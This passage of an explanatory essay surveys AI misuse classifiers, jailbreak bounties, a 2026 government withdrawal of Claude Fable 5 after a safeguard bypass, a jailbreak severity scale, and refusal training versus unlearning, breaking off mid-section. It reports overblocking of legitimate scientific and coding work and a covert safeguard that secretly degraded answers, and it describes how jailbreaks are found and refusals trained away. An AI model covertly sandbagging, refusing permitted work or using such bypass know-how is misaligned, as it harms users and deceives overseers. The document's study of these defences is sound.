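OpenAI's GPT-4o generates speech directly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that, on rare occasions in testing, the model began to imitate the voice of the person it was talking to. A product that did this on request could help a criminal impersonate someone's relative on the phone.

OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices, which it had created with actors. It trained the model to use them and added a classifier that checked the audio against the chosen voice as the model spoke and ended the conversation if the two didn't match. In the company's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages.

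OpenAI had samples of every permitted voice, so the classifier could block any other voice without inferring the user's intent or needing a list of the voices a criminal might want. Disguising the output wouldn't help an impostor much, because it has to sound like the victim. OpenAI could be strict because few customers had a pressing need for another voice.

Instructions for making a weapon are much harder to recognise. They can be written in any language or split across many messages, and much of the chemistry is also in textbooks. An operator can't check an answer against an approved sample, so it has to train a classifier to distinguish weapon instructions from ordinary chemistry.

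### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a written set of rules, which they call a constitution, to train classifiers on this boundary. It lists harmless categories, such as explaining the properties of household chemicals, and harmful ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a model without refusal training write requests and answers across the categories. They translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and added a pool of harmless queries. They then fine-tuned language models on this data to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

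The system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. This let users read the answer as it was generated.

The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who can't tell a wrong answer from a right one needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6% (0.6^10). Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker may find some missing answers elsewhere, but the example shows why a jailbreak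 that works only occasionally is much less dangerous than a universal one.

To test a prototype, the researchers offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons answered. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the methods in their 113 reports got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model provided. One seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced the result to a bug in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

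The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The researchers then built a lighter version that covered only chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a longer list of harmless categories. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the same model with only its refusal training. No single system had both the prototype's thousands of hours of human testing and the lighter version's low refusal rate, though summaries of this research sometimes combine them.

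In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood 339 people for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. They had some help that a real attacker would lack, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't repair the classifiers during the week.

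### Two stages in the 2026 version

The 2025 design checked requests and answers separately, and testers found attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate for the older design (13 in 695,000). But the new classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older ones, so the researchers looked for a way to run it on only a small part of the traffic.

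Their solution was to put a much cheaper check in front of it. As a language model reads a request and writes its answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the system normally uses once and discards. The first check, a linear probe, reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

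p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word won't trigger the classifier. This takes very little computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion operations for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

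If the probe's score stays low, the answer continues and no other classifier runs. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the second stage, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and this classifier at 45%, and the system blocks the answer if that score is too high. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe can also be oversensitive, since a false alarm at the first stage uses only a little computing time and the user never notices it. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

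A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the developer has to train a new one for each model. Although it uses those activations, a probe is still a gate, and anyone running their own copy of the model could leave it out.

| System | Testing | Result | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 4,720 hours by people | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | High |
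| 2025 lighter version | 10,000 automated attacks | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| 2026 two-stage system with probe | 1,736 hours by people | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak | 0.05% | About 1% |

The last figure in the table comes from Anthropic's summary of the 2026 work, which also describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The new design accounts for only part of that drop, because a system of the older, two-classifier type refused only 0.073% of production traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it. The clearest gains from the final design were that it used less compute and was harder to attack successfully.

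The absence of a universal jailbreak in human testing also calls for some caution, because a bounty programme gives better evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find than of whether one exists. Participants had likewise found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. Experts working outside the programme then found some, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

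### What a low error rate means at scale

A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier detects 99% of the harmful ones. The classifier will catch 99 and miss one. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, it will block about 100,000 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it will block about 5,000.

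In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then the share of blocked requests that really are harmful is:

d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | About 0.1% |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | About 2% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | About 50% |

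Even at 0.05%, the classifier blocks about 50 innocent people for every would-be attacker, so an operator that banned accounts after a single alarm would mostly ban the wrong people. Staff might be able to review 5,000 cases, but reviewing 100,000 would be much harder. False alarms also affect some users more than others. Most people who use a chatbot for recipes or emails will never trigger one, while a chemist might do so every day. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions.

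Users can get past a classifier by trying repeatedly, as they can with a system prompt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 69 attempts, and a good attacker also learns from failures. An operator can counter this by watching for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, since repeated alarms are far stronger evidence of bad intent than a single one.

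### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic used this two-stage method to release Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. New classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detects one of these, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

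The fallback works differently in the apps and the main API. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the apps automatically switch to Opus and tell the user. The main API blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has turned on automatic fallback. If a company overlooks this setting, its product may sometimes give no answer.

A false alarm bothers users much less when it triggers a fallback than when it triggers a refusal, because they still get an answer from a capable model. This is one reason Anthropic could accept a trigger rate that would be intolerable if every alarm ended the conversation. An attacker can still use Opus 4.8, so the gate withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. That difference is large in cybersecurity. In a test using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4%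 of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

These classifiers can also impede legitimate scientific work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback, but it suggests that diverted users get noticeably worse performance than the product's headline scores indicate.

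Long tasks are also difficult to police. A classifier can often judge a single question immediately, but an agent may complete part of an attack before there is enough evidence to intervene. On ExploitBench, where models try to develop attacks on the engine that runs web code in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

### The safety margin

In a later post on the classifiers, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits some outright, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. It also aims to block "high-risk dual use", which includes developing attack code and testing a client's network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this work every day, but a classifier can't verify their authorisation from the text. Anthropic expects to keep blocking these requests for Fable 5 until it has better ways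 to give access only to known good actors.

Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other available models can find, is mostly useful to defenders. Anthropic allows many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large share. It doesn't intend to block ordinary debugging, software updates or analysis of activity logs, though its classifiers block some of these requests too.

Anthropic calls the deliberate overblocking a safety margin. It sets the classifier's threshold well within the range of harmless requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. If the threshold were where real danger begins, small classifier errors would let dangerous requests through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin also makes many jailbreaks less effective. An attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches a request in the margin, which is probably harmless,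 and would need a much better method to reach the dangerous ones.

The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Anthropic model, and Anthropic has since widened it for coding and narrowed it for biology. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass, which led to the model's temporary withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. At launch, Fable 5 sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus. In August, Anthropic announced changes that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms or laboratory results.

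Anthropic's system card for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, describes a wider cybersecurity margin because the model is more capable. A wider margin normally produces more false positives, but the safeguards produce fewer than Fable 5's did at launch, so the classifiers must have become better at telling harmful requests from benign ones. The safeguards still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

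### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people using it to build competing frontier models. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which disclosed that the safeguard would be invisible to users. It would make Fable's own answers less effective instead of switching to Opus. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's activations or applying a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

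The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the people it most wanted to stop were also the most willing to break that rule. Secrecy helps because an attacker who sees a block knows to reword the request and try again, while one who receives a plausible but mediocre answer may not realise that the system intervened.

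Covert limits are also hidden from innocent users. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to cutting-edge tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that "secret sabotage" supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power.

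Howard's objection applies to any restriction on AI research, hidden or not. Keeping this restriction secret caused separate harm. A researcher whom the classifier flagged by mistake could have spent days on deliberately weakened code without knowing there was anything to appeal. A rate of 0.03% is 3,000 out of every 10 million requests, and the other users couldn't be sure they weren't affected. Outside tests of the model would also have become harder to trust.

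Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The revised system card describes the AI-development safeguard as another visible fallback to Opus. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, because the restriction remained.

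### How hard the classifiers are to beat

According to the system card, Anthropic aims for its cybersecurity classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. It doesn't expect them to hold indefinitely, and would try to detect and repair any serious breach before anyone could use it widely.

The main evidence for Fable's safeguards at launch was a bug bounty in which about 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. Most of that effort went into a public contest that used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and completed two of the simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. The participants also worked under restrictions that real attackers could avoid: they had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation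 after a block.

An internal Anthropic test did allow rewinding. An automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete each of a set of short hacking tasks. It completed 57% of them with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards and 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, so the 5% completed with Fable 5 may not have included anything very dangerous.

Skilled people made more progress. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't yet get it to complete long tasks reliably. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days adapting an earlier method, then used it to get Opus 4.8, with Fable-like safeguards, to attack a flaw in Firefox. The method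 worked on one difficult task and was not a universal jailbreak.

These results are hard to compare with other companies' products, because developers tend to test their own safeguards in different ways. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a common measure. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, built a toolkit that combines elements of known jailbreaks into new ones, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak with the toolkit.

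Developing a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every subject tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, an attack for cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and FAR.AI argues that developers could close it with defences already in use elsewhere.

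The $14,000 figure is a lower bound on the cost of one kind of search. FAR.AI tested a representative set of attacks, held some attacks back, and assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who learned from early results found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Other testers have reported a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result but shows that a clean score guarantees little. FAR.AI had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so it wasn't a complete outsider when it produced its ranking.

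Attackers can choose among models, and FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest frontier model within reach. If Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can spend $58 on Grok instead, so strong classifiers on Fable do little to prevent harm that Grok can also assist with. The classifiers are most useful for abilities that weaker models lack, such as turning a browser flaw into a working attack nine times out of ten, and only until a poorly guarded model gains the same abilities.

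## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the release pause in November

The US government imposed restrictions that took Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide three days after its release. Researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards meant to keep the model's strongest hacking abilities from the public. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, called the restrictions the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

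Anthropic and the government disagreed about how to judge a gate once someone has got past it. Anthropic compared what the researchers obtained with what anyone could already get from other models. Officials seem to have worried more about what else the classifiers were blocking. In November, Anthropic itself judged its classifiers unfavourably and paused the release of new frontier models.

### From launch to shutdown

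Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. The next day, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rigorous testing of advanced models. Amodei wrote that if a model failed to meet high safety standards, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

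By the end of that week the government knew of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud business. According to Anthropic, the researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic did not say how much time or money this took.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* mentions warnings from Amazon and others that people could jailbreak the models for malicious purposes. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Amodei argued in several calls with senior officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak.

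The argument failed, and at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

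Americans were still formally allowed to use Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone late that evening. Payment cards and internet addresses are weak evidence of citizenship, and even a customer who passed the checks for vetted access might employ foreign engineers. The company's older models stayed available.

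Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours only because customers had never had the weights.

### What the government feared

The administration did not publish the directive or explain it at the time. The reported reasons come from leaked letters, officials' later remarks and people close to the talks. Wingrove and Metz report that officials feared people could get around the guardrails. PYMNTS reports that Lutnick cited laws in the letter that allow export controls on civilian technology an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

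Anthropic's own decisions support a reasonable case for the government to act. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that the company had judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release publicly. The non-profit argues that if users could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the public version could pose risks serious enough to prompt government intervention in any other technology. Fable and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a complete failure of the classifiers would have exposed much of the capability Anthropic had withheld.

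Officials also had to act before they could be sure how far the bypass went. Amazon, a credible source, had got something out of the model that its developer meant to block. The same method might have worked on harder and more valuable targets, or it might have yielded nothing beyond what Amazon obtained. Taking the model down while specialists investigated was disruptive but reversible, whereas nobody could recall an attack tool once someone had obtained it.

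The weak point in this case is the Center's condition that the model is easy to jailbreak, because one successful bypass doesn't make it so. The directive also didn't match the danger well. It left Americans free to use the model, although a classifier that fails for a foreign hacker also fails for an American one. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users were vetted defenders already working without the cybersecurity classifiers, so a way past those classifiers was no use to them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that losing access to Mythos weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

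Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most careful account of the legal side, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under this law the Commerce Department can tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it has done so fairly regularly for chip sales to certain buyers in China. Using such a letter to cut off every foreigner from a commercial product was unprecedented. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its feud with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier that year. Just Security didn't endorse the suspicion, but said the Commerce Department could end it by describing the threat and the steps needed to remove it. It also suggested that, without broader safety rules, officials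 may have had no tool other than one-off private orders.

### What Anthropic said the bypass had reached

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night of the order, called the affair a misunderstanding. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a small number of minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said the government had so far described its evidence only verbally.

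Anthropic spent part of the next two weeks testing this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

This is an argument about uplift, meaning what a model adds to the tools a person already has. If an attacker can get the same code from Haiku, the gate's failure on Fable hasn't made anyone more dangerous. The argument is strong for the outputs in Amazon's report but weaker for the bypass technique, because a task that every model can complete can't show whether the bypass would also have worked on a task that only Fable could complete. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on much harder targets and see where the classifiers stopped it.

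Anthropic answered that the technique had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin, and described the result as routine defensive work. But in July it listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it aims to block, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. One item in Amazon's report therefore looks closer to what Anthropic aims to block than the word "routine" suggests, although it exploited an easy flaw.

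Anthropic also objected to the precedent. Every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and the company argued that recalling models on this evidence would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The cheap universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI later found for Grok and Gemini support the point about consistency, because a government applying June's standard evenly would have had to act on those models first.

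Anthropic still held Amodei's view that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this decision followed no transparent statutory process and, in its view, had no sound technical basis.

An independent technical verdict would have helped, and the Commerce Department, whose officials ordered the restrictions, had testers who could give one. Researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, they agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is public only in Anthropic's paraphrase, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't establish how serious Amazon's finding was. The UK AI Security Institute's partial success in jailbreaking Fable suggests a more mixed picture.

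### The repair and the return

Anthropic's staff met officials by video and, on 15 June, in person at the Commerce Department. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick. Amodei kept a low profile, and people familiar with the talks said this reduced friction.

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic began restoring it to a set of US organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. Lutnick's letter didn't mention Fable 5, so the version without cybersecurity classifiers came back first, for a short list of approved users, while the heavily filtered version stayed off. For the moment, officials trusted user vetting more than request filtering. Wingrove and Metz read the continued restriction on Fable 5 as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits.

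The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day in Anthropic's own apps and on its API. The cloud resellers were to follow as quickly as possible. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is hardly a technical criterion. Days earlier, Wingrove and Metz had found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

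The main technical change was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. The fix did not change the model's weights, and the relaunch came less than three weeks after the order.

After the repair, the classifiers flagged programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If Anthropic was right about the report, those users lost some of the model's help so that the company could block answers already available from Haiku. The repair may still have been worthwhile if the method could have achieved more than Amazon did with it. Blocking one known technique is also a modest achievement, because the success rate doesn't measure how well the classifier would block techniques nobody has reported.

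Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes. The US government had already worked with Anthropic on attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security, which the Center for AI Safety describes as asking companies to provide new models 30 days before general release. None of this had produced agreement on what to do when a tester gets past the safeguards.

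Other developers felt the effects. OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor uses it to score a technique on four axes.

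| Axis | What the assessor considers | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the same technique works on | Success across many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Success on the first or second try |
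| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A method already in public circulation |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is informational, even if the technique is widely known, effortless and works on everything.

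Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. This prevents a company from explaining away an embarrassing score. Assessors might raise the level because of a single very damaging output, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it was narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it because of a weakness that the developer can't fix soon.

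Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, the level would be high because the attacker would have gained a great deal. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the level is zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

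This rule generalizes the argument Anthropic had made about Amazon's report. On Anthropic's account, the report would presumably score zero for capability gain and be assessed no further. The rest of the formula would not reassure an official who doubted that score, since a zero makes the other axes irrelevant. The floor would not help either, because it applies only after someone has chosen the scores. A developer inclined to play down a finding could do so when scoring capability gain.

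Measuring jailbreaks against other tools can leave a shared weakness unfixed. Suppose three companies release models that can all write the same dangerous attack code, and jailbreaks exist for each. Each company can point to the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero. Each score is accurate, since fixing one model alone wouldn't keep the code from attackers, but if all three companies reason this way, nobody fixes anything. The scale is a sensible guide to which reports a developer should handle first, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the industry's safeguards are good enough together.

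Anthropic called the scale an early draft and invited criticism. It opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe findings, such as a jailbreak attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

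### The release pause in November

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it, he disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

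Some news coverage conflated this pause with Amodei's decision, announced in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks, until January. The training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The release pause concerns what customers might do with a finished model and lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

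Customers kept access to the existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as still available. The first two had come out three weeks earlier. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had moved in the preceding months.

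Amodei described the delays as costly, but investors didn't seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The announcement also came at an awkward time for the company's reputation, because a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared earlier that month that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

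Most of the criticism concerned the wider plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than hold back particular models until their safeguards catch up. The release pause, an example of the second approach, keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it but still lets the company learn from the model and build on it.

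The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was more favourable about existing products. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving aside the economic and social effects. But he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence. A better classifier wouldn't answer that objection, because filtering customers' requests is no remedy for a model that its developer can't control.

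### Comparing the two decisions

Anthropic's reasoning about uplift can support both its defence of its classifiers in June and its judgment in November that they were inadequate, because the two decisions concerned different models. In June it argued that the bypass had exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do. A more capable model has more abilities that no other public model shares, so the same lapse in its classifiers could give an attacker something new, and a filter that is good enough for one generation may be too weak for the next.

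Even so, Anthropic conceded part of the government's case in November by accepting that doubts about a classifier can justify keeping a model from the public before anyone has shown that a bypass led to harm. In June it had complained that nobody had shown it a jailbreak with a harmful result. The two positions are compatible if the burden of proof changes at launch, so that a developer must show that a new model is safe enough to release and a government must show that an existing one is dangerous enough to recall. Such a rule has a practical justification, because withdrawing Fable 5 interrupted people's work and postponing a launch does not, but it would also reward companies for releasing early.

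The timing made the November decision much easier to carry out, and the company could make it without identifying anyone's nationality. Outsiders still had little to check it against, because the government had kept its reasons for the June order private and, in the sentence announcing the pause, Amodei mentions a "standard" but gives no detection rate, hours of expert attack or other measure of it. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary, secretive judgements. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would still prefer that officials make those judgements than leave companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

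## Changing the trained model: refusal training and unlearning

When Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not change the weights. A developer can also change the weights, through refusal training or unlearning. These changes still apply when someone runs the model without the operator's filters, but anyone who has the weights can usually retrain the model too.

### What refusal training changes

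In the simplest form of refusal training, a developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse such requests. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Neither method penalises the model for retaining the chemistry knowledge or hacking skill that a full answer would have used.

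Tests on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, show how much capability a model's refusals can conceal. The released model scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

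Refusals learned in training work on every surface, whereas each host has to run its own classifier. A company that uses the model through an API gets the refusals even if it writes its own system prompt, and so does a reseller that hosts its own copy.

But refusals are easy to train away. The OpenAI researchers cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. Many people with much less equipment have published "uncensored" versions of other open models. Once someone has published such a version, anyone can download it.

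### How unlearning works

Unlearning needs two collections of text, one covering the topic to remove and one covering what the model should keep. The method called gradient difference trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

θ stands for the model's weights, and each L on the right is a loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting a collection of text. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to do badly on the forbidden topic, while the second term preserves its performance on everything else.

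Other methods keep this two-part structure but change the first part. One pushes the model towards giving all next tokens equal probability on the forbidden topic, which makes its answers uninformative. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when it processes text on that topic and keeps them close to their original values on other text.

A model that answers badly after unlearning may have lost the information, or may still contain it in a form that ordinary questions don't bring out. Asking more questions can't reliably show which is true. A better test is to train the model a little more and see how much of the ability returns.

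### How much comes back

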